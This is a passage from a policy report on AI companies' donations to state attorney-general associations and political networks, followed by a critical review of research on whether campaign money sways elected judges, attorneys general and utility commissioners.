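Oracle, which is building data centres with OpenAI, gave $50,000 to DAGA and $25,000 to RAGA. Google's sister company Waymo gave DAGA $25,000. Any gifts in the last four months of the campaign would appear only in later filings.

The seven companies in the table gave a little over $2 million in all, which is small next to what the associations raise. The two associations raised about $57 million in 2025, and DAGA raised another $9.6 million in the first three months of 2026, according to the Democratic Attorneys General Association's *DAGA Raises $9.6 Million in First Quarter* (2026). The companies supplied at most about 3 percent of this money, and the true share is lower because these totals leave out much of 2026. Neither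 association would be in trouble if one AI company stopped giving. Jennings's position was different, because a single group spent as much on her race as her whole campaign did.

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic are new donors, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have given DAGA similar amounts before. Google's donations to DAGA rose from $50,000 in 2020 to $300,000 between November 2025 and June 2026.

Google's giving to RAGA for 2026 is more fairly compared with its giving for 2018 than for 2022. Aratani (2026), in *Top US firms that backed Voting Rights Act donate to groups working*, reported that Google gave RAGA $100,400 for the 2018 elections, $50,000 for 2022 and $325,000 so far for 2026. The 2026 total is more than six times the amount for 2022 but only a little over three times the amount for 2018. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all cut or stopped their giving to state political groups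 for 2022, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. RAGA was under scrutiny then because of automated calls urging people to join the march on the Capitol, which its leaders said they had not known about.

Other industries are giving more too. *Corporate Donations to State AGs Are Setting Records* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's explanation that businesses increasingly turn to attorneys general on antitrust matters as the federal government has stepped back from antitrust trials. Aratani reported that companies supplied 39 percent of RAGA's money for the 2026 elections. A larger donation from Google partly reflects the office's growing importance to all large companies, and AI is only one of the reasons for that.

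### The political networks in state races

The AI industry's big political networks spend most of their money on Congress, but some of it reaches the states. Jenkins's figure of $140 million for Leading the Future, the network that opposes strict state rules, is hard to check. WYSU (2026), carrying an NPR report based on federal filings, put the amount raised at more than $75 million in June. The gap may reflect later gifts, pledges, or money held by an allied nonprofit. Pledged money may also never arrive. According to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

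By August, Leading the Future had endorsed 18 candidates for state legislatures, all Republicans. It spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas, and pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Meta's groups planned to spend $65 million on state candidates, including in California, Illinois and Texas. Meta and Google together set up a $10 million group for California legislative races.

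Governors and legislators don't adjudicate disputes, but a governor may appoint the people who do. Florida's governor appoints the state's utility commissioners and appeal judges, so the money supporting Donalds could matter in a dispute over a data centre's power bill, even though the commissioners don't run for office.

Public First Action has shown more interest in attorneys general. Early in 2026 it planned to send a questionnaire to candidates for attorney general, governor and Congress, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The questions covered transparency, child protection, whistleblowers and the balance between state and federal rules. The questionnaire is an example of the selection effect, but candidates' answers can also act as promises. An attorney general who told a donor in March that AI companies need strict oversight may find it awkward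 to close an investigation of one the following year.

Industry groups are also spending on the fight over data centres. Build American AI, a nonprofit allied with Leading the Future, said on 31 August that it had $50 million and would campaign for data centre construction, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, reports that the nonprofit was also planning a super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates. The main trade group for data centres, the Data Center Coalition, has set up local advocacy groups in eight states, including Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia.

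Ohio, Kansas and Delaware, the first three states in Build American AI's campaign, all elected an attorney general in November. The margin was 0.6 percentage points in Ohio and 1.2 in Kansas, so a modest sum could have mattered far more there than in Delaware. Moore's account does not connect the campaign to either of those close races. State campaign filings often leave out advertisements that praise data centres and name no candidate, so someone who checks only those filings could miss a campaign that millions of voters saw.

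### Races for judges and utility commissioners

The Tech Oversight Project's count of AI money in state races, which Jenkins used, is broken down by state and does not separate out races for supreme courts or utility commissions. It found most of the money in eight states. These include Alabama, Georgia and South Dakota, which elect their utility commissioners, and Alabama, Illinois, Ohio and Texas, which choose supreme court justices in partisan elections. The AI groups were therefore active in states that elect these officials, but any figure for how much of their money went to those races would be a guess.

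A reader can list every outside group that spent on a race and then look up each group's donors. Names to look for include Public First Action, the Statehouse Fund, Leading the Future, Building the Future, the groups that Meta funds, and the local electricity utility, which often shares a data-centre developer's interest in getting a new power plant approved. If a donor is a nonprofit, companies' own announcements may show who funded it. Finding nothing proves little in a judicial race, because most interest-group spending on those races falls under weak disclosure rules.

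### Three ways to misread the trail

In the spring of 2026 Google, Meta and Amazon each gave equal amounts to DAGA and RAGA. Matching gifts do little to change which party wins, so the donors were probably not trying to select officials who agreed with them. They may well have wanted access to whoever won, and Jeanne Hanna, research chief at the Center for Political Accountability, told Aratani that companies often give for that reason. Gifts to both sides don't necessarily cancel out, because they can give whoever wins a reason to please the same donor.

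Rival networks can also spend money on the same candidate. Public First Action ran advertisements for Donalds in Florida, citing his apparent opposition to a federal override of state AI laws, while Leading the Future, which wants a single national framework, also supported him. Presumably, either one of them had misjudged Donalds or both wanted to be on good terms with the favourite.

Totals for the two camps can mislead as well. Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits on election spending, counts over $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to groups linked to the industry. It includes Anthropic among those donors, so the two totals may partly overlap, and subtracting one from the other would not show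 which side is ahead. Money that moves between groups can also be counted twice. The $525,000 in Delaware is included in the amounts raised by both Public First Action and the Statehouse Fund.

Ads funded by AI industry money often do not mention AI. The Statehouse Fund's ads praised Jennings for suing the Trump administration and do not appear to mention AI. The Tech Oversight Project has collected more than 175 ads from AI-funded groups, and most of them leave AI out. Baker noted that Public First Action has run an ad against immigration enforcement in North Carolina and one in favour of sealing the border in Texas. The groups choose subjects they think will win votes, so the only way to find the donor is to start from the committee's name in the small print. This also weakens the defence that voters heard both sides and chose, because the Statehouse Fund does not appear to have told Delaware's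 voters that AI was at stake.

The third mistake is to treat timing as proof. On 4 May 2026 xAI gave DAGA $25,000, its first gift to either association. Ten days earlier Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, had agreed to suspend enforcement of the AI law that xAI was suing to block. The gift may have been a reward for Weiser's decision, but xAI may equally have wanted a better relationship with Democratic attorneys general in general. The Justice Department had joined xAI's side on the day Weiser agreed, which gave him a legal reason to pause. Term limits kept him from running for attorney general again, and DAGA had raised over a thousand times that amount in 2025. xAI was also in litigation with another Democrat, Rob Bonta of California, whose office was investigating the company.

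OpenAI's first gifts were $75,000 to DAGA in April 2025 and the same amount to RAGA a month later. When it gave to DAGA, two Democrats, Jennings and Bonta, were reviewing its restructuring, and no Republican had a say in the review. The DAGA gift alone would look like an attempt to please the reviewers, but the matching sums fit a company introducing itself to attorneys general of both parties better than they fit a payment for one decision. OpenAI may still have hoped the first gift would help.

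The RAGA gift did not stop Republicans from challenging OpenAI either. In May 2026 Montana's Austin Knudsen and nine other attorneys general asked the federal Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's planned share offering closely, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). Florida's James Uthmeier sued the company the next month. These actions don't show that the gift had no effect, because nobody knows whether more attorneys general would have acted without it.

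Enforcement may sometimes prompt a gift. Cozen O'Connor's *Google to Pay $1.3B to TX* (2025) reports that Texas won its settlement over Google's alleged deceptive data collection in May 2025. Google's largest gifts to both associations came about a year later. A company that has paid $1.4 billion has good reason to want goodwill in these offices, whether or not the officials ever act in its favor.

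Gifts also commonly coincide with official actions by chance because attorneys general now act on AI so often. In at least seven of the first eleven months of 2026, at least one attorney general sued, investigated or subpoenaed an AI company, asked a regulator to examine one, or made a deal with one in court. A gift made on a random day in that period would have had about a 64 percent chance of falling in the same month as one of these actions.

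## Reading the evidence on donors and elected judges

Researchers began studying donors and judges long before AI companies took an interest in state elections. They have mostly treated business donors as one group and checked whether judges who receive more of that group's money rule more often for businesses. An AI company sued by an attorney general would count as a business in these studies, but the researchers did not look at AI companies separately.

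Joanna Shepherd, a law professor and economist at Emory University, and Michael Kang, a law professor at Northwestern University, did most of the national research. Their results usually point in the same direction, but the papers share authors, methods and some of the data, so ten of them provide much weaker evidence than ten independent studies would.

### The link between business money and votes

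Shepherd's 2009 paper covered virtually every state supreme court decision from 1995 to 1998. Contributions from business groups, labour groups, doctors, insurance companies and lawyers were all associated with a higher chance that a judge would vote for the side the donors favoured. Judges who needed Republican voters to keep their seats, especially in partisan elections, voted more often for businesses over individuals and against defendants in criminal appeals, while judges who needed Democratic voters leaned the other way. Rulings also changed when the voters' politics changed. Some rulings that seem to defer to donors may therefore be responses to voters who want the same things.

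In *The Partisan Price of Justice*, Kang and Shepherd (2011) studied business donations using every state supreme court case over four years. The more money judges had received from business groups, the more likely they were to vote for businesses. When Kang and Shepherd separated partisan from nonpartisan contested elections, the link was statistically significant (too strong to be easily explained by chance) only for judges who had won partisan elections. They concluded that parties help create the link and supported replacing partisan elections with nonpartisan methods.

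By 2013, the cases in earlier research were more than a decade old. Candidates for state supreme courts had raised $83.3 million in the 1990s and $206.9 million in the following decade, and *Citizens United* had freed companies to spend independently on elections. Shepherd (2013) therefore built a new data set for *Justice at Risk*. A team of researchers read 2,345 business cases that state supreme courts decided between 2010 and 2012, and matched the justices' votes with more than 175,000 contribution records. The data covered 439 justices and about 10,100 votes. The American Constitution Society, a progressive legal group, paid for the work and made the data public.

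The team counted a vote as pro-business if it left the business better off than before the ruling, and dropped cases with businesses on both sides. Shepherd then used a regression, which estimates the link between two things while holding others constant, to compare justices of the same party in states with similar politics and injury law. Shepherd also adjusted for the strength of each case. If a justice's colleagues voted for the business more often than their own politics and donors would predict, the business probably had a strong legal argument, so the justice's vote for it is weaker evidence of donor influence.

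After these adjustments, a justice who got 1 percent of campaign money from business would vote for the business side 46.2 percent of the time. At 10 percent of campaign money the figure is 57.9 percent, at 25 percent it is 62.1 percent, and at half it is 65.4 percent. The last figure, almost two-thirds, is the report's best-known finding. But most of the rise comes between 1 and 10 percent of campaign money, and going from 10 to 50 percent adds only 7.5 percentage points.

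The curve has this shape because Shepherd measured business money on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling is an equal step. Her estimates can therefore be used to calculate how a doubling would affect a justice whose votes would otherwise split evenly. The last column gives the chance of seeing a link this strong if none existed.

| How justices keep their seats | Average business money per justice | Votes for the business side | Rise if business's share of the money doubles | Chance of such a link by luck |
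|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan election | $289,025 | 59.4% | about 4.6 points | 7% |
| Nonpartisan election | $65,692 | 48.8% | about 3.5 points | 1% |
| Retention election | $6,411 | 47.9% | about 1.4 points | 81% |
| Appointment | $0 | 46.3% | no donors | no donors |

The new data did not confirm the 2011 finding that the link exists only in partisan elections. The link also appeared in nonpartisan races, and the two estimates are much too close, given their uncertainty, to tell where it is stronger. Their order reverses when the measure is dollars instead of shares. Doubling the dollars goes with a rise of about 7 points in nonpartisan elections and about 4 in partisan ones, though the partisan result could easily be due to chance.

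The labels "partisan" and "nonpartisan" may be misleading. Michigan prints no party names beside its supreme court candidates, but former justice Marilyn Kelly described the races as highly partisan. The amount of money in a court's last few elections is a better guide to its exposure to donors than whether the ballot shows parties. In retention elections, there was little business money and no clear link between contributions and justices' votes, though Shepherd warned that the data on those justices were thin.

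The link between business contributions and votes for businesses was stronger among Democratic justices than Republican ones. For Republicans, Shepherd's estimate based on the share of contributions from business could be due to chance. Shepherd suggested that Republicans already vote for businesses so often that more money would change few of their votes. *Partisanship in State Supreme Courts* (Kang and Shepherd, 2015) found that contributions from political parties were associated with votes in the party's direction. By contrast, this link was stronger among Republican judges.

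The effect looks smaller when measured in dollars than in shares. In their 2023 book, Shepherd and Kang estimate that each $10,000 from a business raises the odds of a pro-business vote by about 1 percent on average. For a judge otherwise equally likely to vote either way, $100,000 would then raise the chance of a pro-business vote from 50 to about 52.5 percent. A gift of that size would decide few cases, but it would matter to a company that often appears in the same court.

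### Replications and sceptics

The 2013 data were public, and a later reanalysis of the same 2,345 cases generally reproduced Shepherd's main results. It also found that money from donors outside business, including those opposed to business interests, raised the chance of votes against the business side, which Shepherd had not emphasised. Kang and Shepherd's *The Partisan Foundations of Judicial Campaign Finance* (2013) had already found a similar pattern for broad coalitions, with money from left-leaning groups associated with liberal votes and money from right-leaning groups with conservative ones.

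This evidence can support either side of the argument about judicial elections. People who think judges are much like other politicians may be reassured that any group can compete for influence, but those who think judges should be different have more reason to worry, because the problem would remain even if businesses stopped donating.

Studies of individual courts have produced more mixed results. The political scientist Damon Cann found in 2007 that contributions and decisions were correlated on the Georgia Supreme Court. He and Chris Bonneau later compared three courts and found a link in Michigan and Texas but not in Nevada, which has nonpartisan elections. This is a reason to doubt any national average, since it may combine states where money matters a good deal with states where it hardly matters. Shepherd's separate results for each kind of election only partly address this problem.

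The national studies also rely on contribution records that cover only gifts to the judges' own campaigns, but the AI industry's groups do much of their spending independently. Judges who attract large gifts probably attract independent spending too, so the estimates may include some of its effect, but nobody can tell how much.

According to the American Constitution Society's *Skewed Justice*, justices were less likely to vote for criminal defendants in states where more television advertisements ran during supreme court elections. The groups that pay for these advertisements often care mainly about economic policy, but they accuse judges of being soft on crime because that accusation works. Outside spending can therefore change rulings on subjects that the spenders care little about. The AI groups also run advertisements on other subjects, which could have a similar side effect in judicial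 races. States with more advertisements may differ in other ways too, so this evidence is weaker than the work on contributions.

### The selection problem

All the results so far could come from the selection effect. If business groups back candidates who already favour business, their donations will predict the judges' votes even if they don't influence any judge.

Adjusting for party helps only a little, because judges of the same party differ and donors know a lot about the candidates they support. The timing of donations doesn't settle whether they influence rulings either, since donors may be rewarding earlier rulings.

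The political scientist Madhavi McCall dealt with ideology in another way, by studying disputes between two businesses in the Texas Supreme Court from 1994 to 1997. In such cases, a judge's general sympathy for business does not favor either side. McCall concentrated on votes that a justice's ideology did not explain and found evidence that they tended to favor campaign donors. This is a good answer to the objection that donors simply choose judges who share their politics, though the study covers only one court, in years when Texas judicial campaigns were famously expensive.

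Shepherd acknowledged in 2013 that selection and bias probably both played a part, and argued that money was changing the outcome either way. That is true if money decides who wins elections, but it leaves open how much of the link between donations and rulings is due to bias.

Asking judges directly doesn't help much, because they may not know what influences them. In a survey that Shepherd cites, 46 percent of judges said contributions had at least a little influence on decisions. Otto Kaus, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, said he could never tell how far he had been "subliminally motivated" by the thought that a vote might help him politically.

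### Judges who cannot run again

Mandatory retirement offers a way to separate the two effects. Thirty-two states make judges retire at a fixed age, usually around seventy. A justice elected shortly before that age serves a lame-duck term, knowing from the start that there will be no other campaign.

Donors chose lame-duck justices in the same way as they chose the others, so the selection effect should remain, but these justices no longer need to please donors before another election. If the link between money and votes is weaker among them, the difference is an estimate of the biasing effect. If the link is just as strong, re-election probably has little to do with it.

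Kang and Shepherd first studied money from political parties, using over 500 election disputes from 2005 to 2014, with more than 2,500 votes by over 400 judges. According to the American Constitution Society's *Partisan Justice*, judges favoured their own party more as the party's contributions rose, but this influence "largely disappears" for lame ducks. Election disputes are unusual, however, because the judge's own party has a direct interest in who wins.

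The two scholars' 2023 book, *Free to Judge*, applied the design to contributors more broadly, using three years of supreme court cases from all fifty states. It found that the link between money and votes was half to two-thirds weaker among lame ducks. Taken at face value, this means at least half of the link comes from judges' worries about the next campaign. The finding is the main support for the scholars' proposal that judges serve a single long term.

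Lame ducks differ from other judges in ways that complicate the comparison. They are older and have usually been judges for longer. Many of them first won office when campaigns were cheaper, and donors may have chosen candidates less carefully then. If so, the link would be weaker among lame ducks because the selection effect was weaker, and it would be wrong to interpret the difference as bias. Shepherd and Kang checked whether age, other effects of being in a last term, or how the judges first reached the bench explained the result, and concluded that none did. But the study still compared two different groups of judges, so other differences between them may have affected the result.

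### Following the same justices into their final term

Kang and Shepherd's 2025 essay *Free to Judge Revisited* addresses this difficulty by following individual justices. It compares how supreme court justices who reached the retirement age between 2000 and 2023 each voted in their final term and in the term before it. A justice's background, politics and original donors are largely the same in both terms, so selection is a less likely explanation for any change in the link between donations and votes.

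Few justices qualify for the sample because only nine of the thirty-two states with a retirement age make sitting justices run in contested elections. One of the nine, Oregon, had no justice retire because of the age limit during the period. That left thirty-one justices in Alabama, Louisiana, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina, Ohio, Texas and Washington. Of the four states with the AI laws described earlier, only Texas is in the sample, with one justice.

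For each justice, research assistants selected up to forty cases a year in which a business faced an individual or a government body, choosing at random when there were more than forty. The sample had nearly 6,900 cases. The opponent was a government body in 30 percent of them, as it would be if an attorney general sued an AI company. The justices voted for the business 51 percent of the time, and on average they had received 30.7 percent of their campaign money from business.

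Taking both terms together, Kang and Shepherd reported that each extra percentage point of business money went with a rise of 0.58 points in the chance of a pro-business vote. They then estimated the link separately for each term:

| | Term before the last | Final term |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in pro-business votes for one extra point of business money | 0.53 points | 0.45 points |
| Rise for ten extra points, starting from the average | 5.39 points | 4.62 points |

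The link in the final term is about 15 percent weaker. Kang and Shepherd also reported that it stayed at this lower level throughout the term, even as retirement approached. That fits their explanation, since a judge's last possible campaign is already over when the term begins.

They presented the result as confirmation of the book, and it does point in the same direction. But the book's drop of half to two-thirds is more than three times as large.

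The essay's figures imply that, in the term before the last, a justice who received 40 percent of his or her campaign money from business votes for businesses about 16 percentage points more often than an otherwise identical justice who received 10 percent. If bias accounts for 15 percent of that difference, it changes between two and three votes in every hundred. If it accounts for half to two-thirds, it changes between eight and eleven. Biased votes are a minority of all votes in either case, but the difference would matter a great deal to a company with a case before the court.

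The book's figure may be too high because its lame ducks differ from the judges it compares them with. The essay's figure may be too low because judges keep their habits after a campaign ends. A justice who has written pro-business opinions for eight years has precedents to be consistent with, and may have come to believe the arguments. If fear of losing donors created those views, the final-term votes based on them still result from donor pressure, but the design counts them as selection.

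Gratitude could also explain some of the link that remains in a justice's final term, which Kang and Shepherd attribute to selection. A justice who can no longer run may still feel indebted to the donors who paid for the last campaign. Favoring them for that reason would be capture, even though it falls outside the narrow sense of bias, which is about keeping donors for the next election. A justice in a final term may also have other reasons to please the same people, such as hoping for work as a private arbitrator after retirement. The 15 percent is therefore an estimate of what the prospect of re-election adds, and capture as a whole could be larger.

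### How far to trust the 15 percent

The difference between the two terms is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. The regression works in log-odds, a scale that keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 100 percent. On that scale, the estimates are 0.0228 for the term before the last and 0.0194 for the final term, a difference of 0.0034. Their standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would typically vary by chance, are 0.0040 and 0.0036, both larger than the difference.

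If the two estimates were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time even if re-election made no difference. But the same justices supply both estimates, which can make the comparison much more precise, because an unusual justice who pushes both estimates up hardly changes the gap between them. A simple calculation from the published figures shows that the errors in the two estimates would need a correlation of about 0.9 for the gap to pass the usual 5 percent test. This is possible with so much overlap between the two groups, but the essay doesn't report the actual correlation.

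Kang and Shepherd write that a Wald test, a standard way of checking whether two estimates differ, found the gap statistically significant, but they do not print the test result. Their footnote cites page 123 of their 2023 book, which reports the earlier comparison between different judges and cannot contain a test of the newer data. The most likely explanation is a misplaced citation, but it leaves readers unable to check the essay's most important claim.

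If the test did come out just significant, the plausible range for the drop in the final term would run from almost nothing to about 30 percent. If the estimates were closer to independent, the range would be wide enough to include both a drop of half, as in the book, and a link that grows in the final term. The standard errors may also be too small, because there are only thirty-one justices and the usual correction for repeated votes by the same judge works best with more.

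Other details in the essay suggest that it needed another round of checking:

- One of the adjustments is for cases in which a government body opposed the business. Its estimated effect is +0.981 in the first regression and −1.014 in the second. The other adjustments barely move, so this may be a missing minus sign. Neither figure is statistically significant.
- The regression has separate adjustments for individual and government opponents, although every case is supposed to have one or the other. A regression cannot normally estimate both in that situation. Some cases may involve both kinds of opponent, but then the two adjustments overlap so heavily that their estimates will be unstable.
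- The regressions use 5,783 votes, about 1,100 fewer than the research assistants coded, and the essay does not explain the difference.
- The figure of 0.58 points does not fit the estimate it comes from. A log-odds estimate of 0.0218 can raise a probability by at most a quarter of that amount, or about 0.55 points, and only for a judge who is exactly evenly split. The real figure is probably close to 0.5.

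None of these slips is likely to reverse the main finding that business money predicts votes in both terms. The link is more than five times its standard error in each term, and the paper reports that it holds without the adjustments or with a different kind of regression. The slips matter more for the difference between the two terms' estimates, because a small change in either estimate could double or eliminate it.

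The design is also only partly a before-and-after comparison. Kang and Shepherd adjusted for differences between states and between years, but they did not give each justice a separate baseline. Their estimates come largely from comparing justices who received a lot of business money with justices who received little, separately for each term. A stricter design would test whether each justice moved away from his or her own earlier voting record, and whether the justices with the most business money moved the furthest. With thirty-one justices that test would be weak, but it would match the question better.

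Re-election plausibly accounts for between 15 percent and half of the link between business money and votes, with the lower part of that range more likely. On the size of the effect, the essay deserves more weight than the book because it follows the same people, but its estimate is so uncertain that the book still deserves some. This range is a judgment based on two studies by the same pair of authors, and a careful study by someone else could change it substantially. Other evidence on the question comes from research on North Carolina's experiment with public financing and Shepherd's work on judges who depend on reappointment.

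### Trial judges in Harris County

Almost all of this evidence comes from state supreme courts, but most lawsuits against AI companies begin before a trial judge. Trial judges sit alone, and many of their decisions never reach a higher court. The best evidence on donors and trial judges comes from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. It concerns a favour that is much easier to count than a pro-business vote.

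When a defendant in a felony case cannot afford a lawyer, a Harris County judge usually appoints a private one, and the public pays the fee. Judges are supposed to take the next name from a rotating list known as the wheel. The judges run in partisan elections every four years, and the lawyers on the list may give to their campaigns. In *Pay to Play?*, Sukhatme and Jenkins (2021) combined court records, campaign filings and payment data to see whether donors got more than their share of appointments.

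They covered 290,633 felony cases from January 2005 to May 2018, with 45 judges and 772 lawyers. About a quarter of the lawyers had given to at least one of the judges. The gifts were small, with an average of $338. For each pairing of a lawyer with a judge who had appointed that lawyer at least once, Sukhatme and Jenkins compared donors with non-donors:

| For each lawyer and judge | Lawyer gave to this judge | Lawyer did not |
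|---|---|---|
| Number of pairings | 1,107 | 9,616 |
| Average number of cases | 52.93 | 24.13 |
| Average fees | $31,081 | $13,992 |

The averages agree with the totals in the paper, but the fees and the case numbers cover different periods. Reliable fee data exist only for 2014 to 2018, so Sukhatme and Jenkins's figure of about $590 a case comes from dividing five years of fees by more than thirteen years of cases. The comparison between donors and non-donors still holds, because the mismatch affects both groups.

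Sukhatme and Jenkins found evidence against the innocent explanation that donors get more appointments because they are better lawyers. Donors and non-donors had similar education and experience, and adjusting for these made little difference. The same lawyers got more cases from judges they had given to than from judges they hadn't, which would be odd if skill explained the appointments. Donors' clients also did no better than other clients, and if anything did worse, perhaps because the donors had taken on too many cases.

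The timing of the gifts supports the idea that lawyers donated to start getting appointments. In 54.7 percent of the lawyer-judge pairs with a donation, the first gift came in the year the lawyer became eligible for appointments or in the three years after. Drew Willey, a Houston defence lawyer, told the researchers that a former employer had openly donated to keep getting appointments.

Each dollar a lawyer gave to a judge was associated with $27.95 in fees from that judge. Part of this correlation must reflect friendship or trust that would have brought the lawyer work anyway. Sukhatme and Jenkins admit that differences between lawyers that change over time could still explain some of their results.

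*Judges for Sale* (Yáñez and Sukhatme, 2023) went further, finding that donors received twice as many cases as non-donors in the month of their gift. The paper attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to the contribution itself and the rest to preferences that the lawyer and judge already shared, such as political or personal ties. This report calls the first effect capture and the second selection.

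Sukhatme presented the current version of this work in June 2026. According to the University of Houston Law Center's *Michigan Law Dean Neel Sukhatme Examines Relationship Between Judicial Campaign Contributions* (2026), it covers more than 800,000 case assignments from 2000 to 2020 and puts the return at roughly $6 for each dollar given. That is less than a quarter of the 2021 figure. The two studies cover different periods and measure the return differently, but one would expect a lower estimate after removing work that donors would have got anyway.

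Judges also closed more of the donors' existing cases in the month of a gift, which made room for new ones. The defendants in those cases were more likely to be convicted or jailed. Clients who paid the same lawyers privately did not have worse outcomes, so the lawyers had probably not become worse at their jobs that month.

The two-thirds figure does not apply to a ruling on an AI company, where bias should be smaller. A Harris County judge who appoints a donor gives them a paid job, offers no reasons and faces no appeal, and the donor can see at once whether the contribution worked. A judge who decides whether a chatbot company broke consumer law usually has to explain the decision in writing, and lawyers on both sides look for mistakes in it.

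But some decisions in an AI case are more like the Houston appointments. A trial judge decides how many internal documents a company must hand over, how long the case may take, and sometimes whether to approve a settlement. Appeal courts rarely interfere with these choices, and a company that wins enough of them may never need a favourable ruling on the law.

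## Reading the evidence on donors, attorneys general and utility commissioners

There is much less evidence on attorneys general and utility commissioners than on judges. Courts publish their decisions, so researchers can count every vote, but an attorney general who drops a complaint usually publishes nothing. If a donation leads an attorney general not to pursue a company, there is no case for a database to include.

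Attorneys general also decide alone. Shepherd could judge the strength of a business's case by how a justice's colleagues voted on it, but nobody else in the state rules on whether the attorney general should sue. Utility commissioners vote in public and in groups, but only ten states elect them, and a utility files a rate case only about once every four years, so there are few comparable decisions to study.

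### Donors to narrow winners and narrow losers

The first statistical study of companies' gifts to attorneys general appears to be Wiedemann's *The Firm-Level Effects of Political Connections to State Attorneys General* (2022), a working paper written while Wiedemann was a doctoral student at Yale. Wiedemann collected contributions that publicly traded American companies and their political action committees made to candidates for attorney general between 1990 and 2018, covering 230 elections in the 43 states that elect the office. Wiedemann then searched state enforcement databases for each donor. A company counted as investigated if, within four years of the election, it lost a case brought by the attorney general, settled one, or was the subject of an investigation that the office publicly closed.

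Across the whole sample, companies that had backed the winner were about as likely to face an investigation as companies that had backed the loser, with a difference of no more than about one percentage point in either direction. But this comparison could hide a real effect, because companies that expect trouble have more reason to back the likely winner. A donation might reduce such a company's risk and still leave it as likely to be investigated as other companies.

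Wiedemann therefore used a regression discontinuity, a design that compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, in this case the line between winning and losing an election. When a candidate wins by one point, luck has probably decided the race, so companies that backed the winner should resemble those that backed the loser. If the winner's donors then face fewer investigations, a difference in their earlier risk of investigation is an unlikely explanation. Wiedemann left out companies that gave to both candidates.

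Only 33 elections ended with a margin under five points, and 66 with a margin under ten. In the 33 closest, the sample has 662 donor companies, of which 53 faced an investigation within four years. Wiedemann counted a company once for each election it gave to, so the number of different companies is probably smaller.

Wiedemann estimated the effect in six ways. For each one, a standard procedure chose how close an election had to be to count.

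| Adjustments | Largest margin included | Donors | Change in chance of investigation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 points | 1,653 | −2.9 points | No |
| Year | 3.7 points | 592 | −6.1 points | Yes |
| Industry | 10.0 points | 1,381 | −3.2 points | No |
| Company's staff, assets and market value | 9.6 points | 1,212 | −4.2 points | No |
| Year and industry | 6.0 points | 807 | −6.2 points | Yes |
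| All of these | 6.3 points | 822 | −6.8 points | Yes |

Wiedemann prefers the last version. Companies that had backed the loser faced about an 8 to 9 percent chance of investigation, so a fall of 6 to 7 percentage points would remove most of it. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could be as small as 1.5 points.

All six estimates have the same sign, but only the three that adjust for the year are significant, and those three also use the narrowest margins. Adjusting for the year is reasonable, since attorneys general bring many more cases in some years than in others. But if luck sorted the donors, the adjustment should make the estimate more precise without changing it much, and here it more than doubles the estimate.

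The raw numbers are another reason for doubt. The 53 investigations are 8 percent of the 662 donors, including both winners' and losers' donors. If the risk was 8 to 9 percent for losers' donors and about 2 percent for winners' donors, the combined figure should be nearer 5 percent. The large fall must come mainly from the very closest races, or from how the statistical model fits its lines near the cutoff.

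Wiedemann also ran a randomization inference test on the 22 elections with margins under three points. If backing the winner makes no difference, swapping the winner's donors with the loser's in any election should not matter. There are about 4.2 million ways to make these swaps across the 22 elections, and the real gap in investigations was not unusual among the gaps they produce. Wiedemann calls the investigation result "suggestive", which seems right.

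### Fines and investment

The result on fines is weaker still. Only 36 companies in the 33 closest elections paid a penalty. Wiedemann reports that companies with a connection to the attorney general paid two to three times less. But the estimates are in logarithms, and if these are natural logarithms, as is usual, most imply fines 6 to 28 times smaller. An effect that large is hard to believe and probably comes from a few unusual cases. The result also failed a check on the four years before the election, when the election's outcome could not have affected fines. Among companies that paid fines in those years, those about to gain a connection paid more than the others.

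Wiedemann's clearest result is that, in the year after a close election, the winner's donors increased their buildings and equipment by 4 to 7 percentage points more than the loser's donors did, compared with a normal rate of about 8 percent. The result is statistically significant in every version and passed the randomization test. Wiedemann's explanation is that companies invest more when they worry less about enforcement.

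That explanation seems too weak for the size of the effect. A company with an 8 percent chance of a state investigation over four years has little to fear from one, so removing most of that risk should not raise its investment by half. Something else may have changed for these companies when their candidate won. A new governor from the same party is one possibility, but the effect was not significantly different when the governor came from the other party. Whatever the cause, an increase in investment is only indirect evidence that an attorney general has done a donor a favour.

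### Money or shared views

Wiedemann also considers another possible explanation, that attorneys general favour companies that share their views. The design cannot rule this out, because a close race randomises who wins but not which candidate each company backs.

Suppose a chatbot company donates to a candidate for attorney general who has said for ten years that parents, rather than prosecutors, should decide which apps children use. The candidate wins by half a point, and the company is never investigated. It might well have been investigated if the candidate had lost, so the company benefited from a lucky win, but the new attorney general would have taken the same view without the gift. A regression discontinuity on close elections measures this selection effect together with any capture.

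Wiedemann finds shared ideology a less plausible explanation. Companies usually give for profit, and if ideology explained the benefit, it should be larger when a Republican wins, since Republicans are generally friendlier to business. The benefit was about the same for both parties. But this test is weak with so few close elections, and companies may agree with a Democratic candidate on the one issue that concerns them.

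Wiedemann also found that the effect did not differ significantly between large and small gifts, which fits the rival reading slightly better. If money bought leniency, one would expect larger gifts to buy more of it, although legal limits keep most direct gifts small.

A third possibility is that an attorney general treats their own donors normally and is harsher to companies that funded the opponent. The gap between the two groups would look the same. This would still be capture, because the official would be punishing companies for withholding support, but the companies at risk would be those that backed the losing candidate.

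The best way to separate selection from bias in judges was to look at those in their final term. Wiedemann wanted to do the same for attorneys general, but only three of the close elections were won by someone who could not run again after that term.

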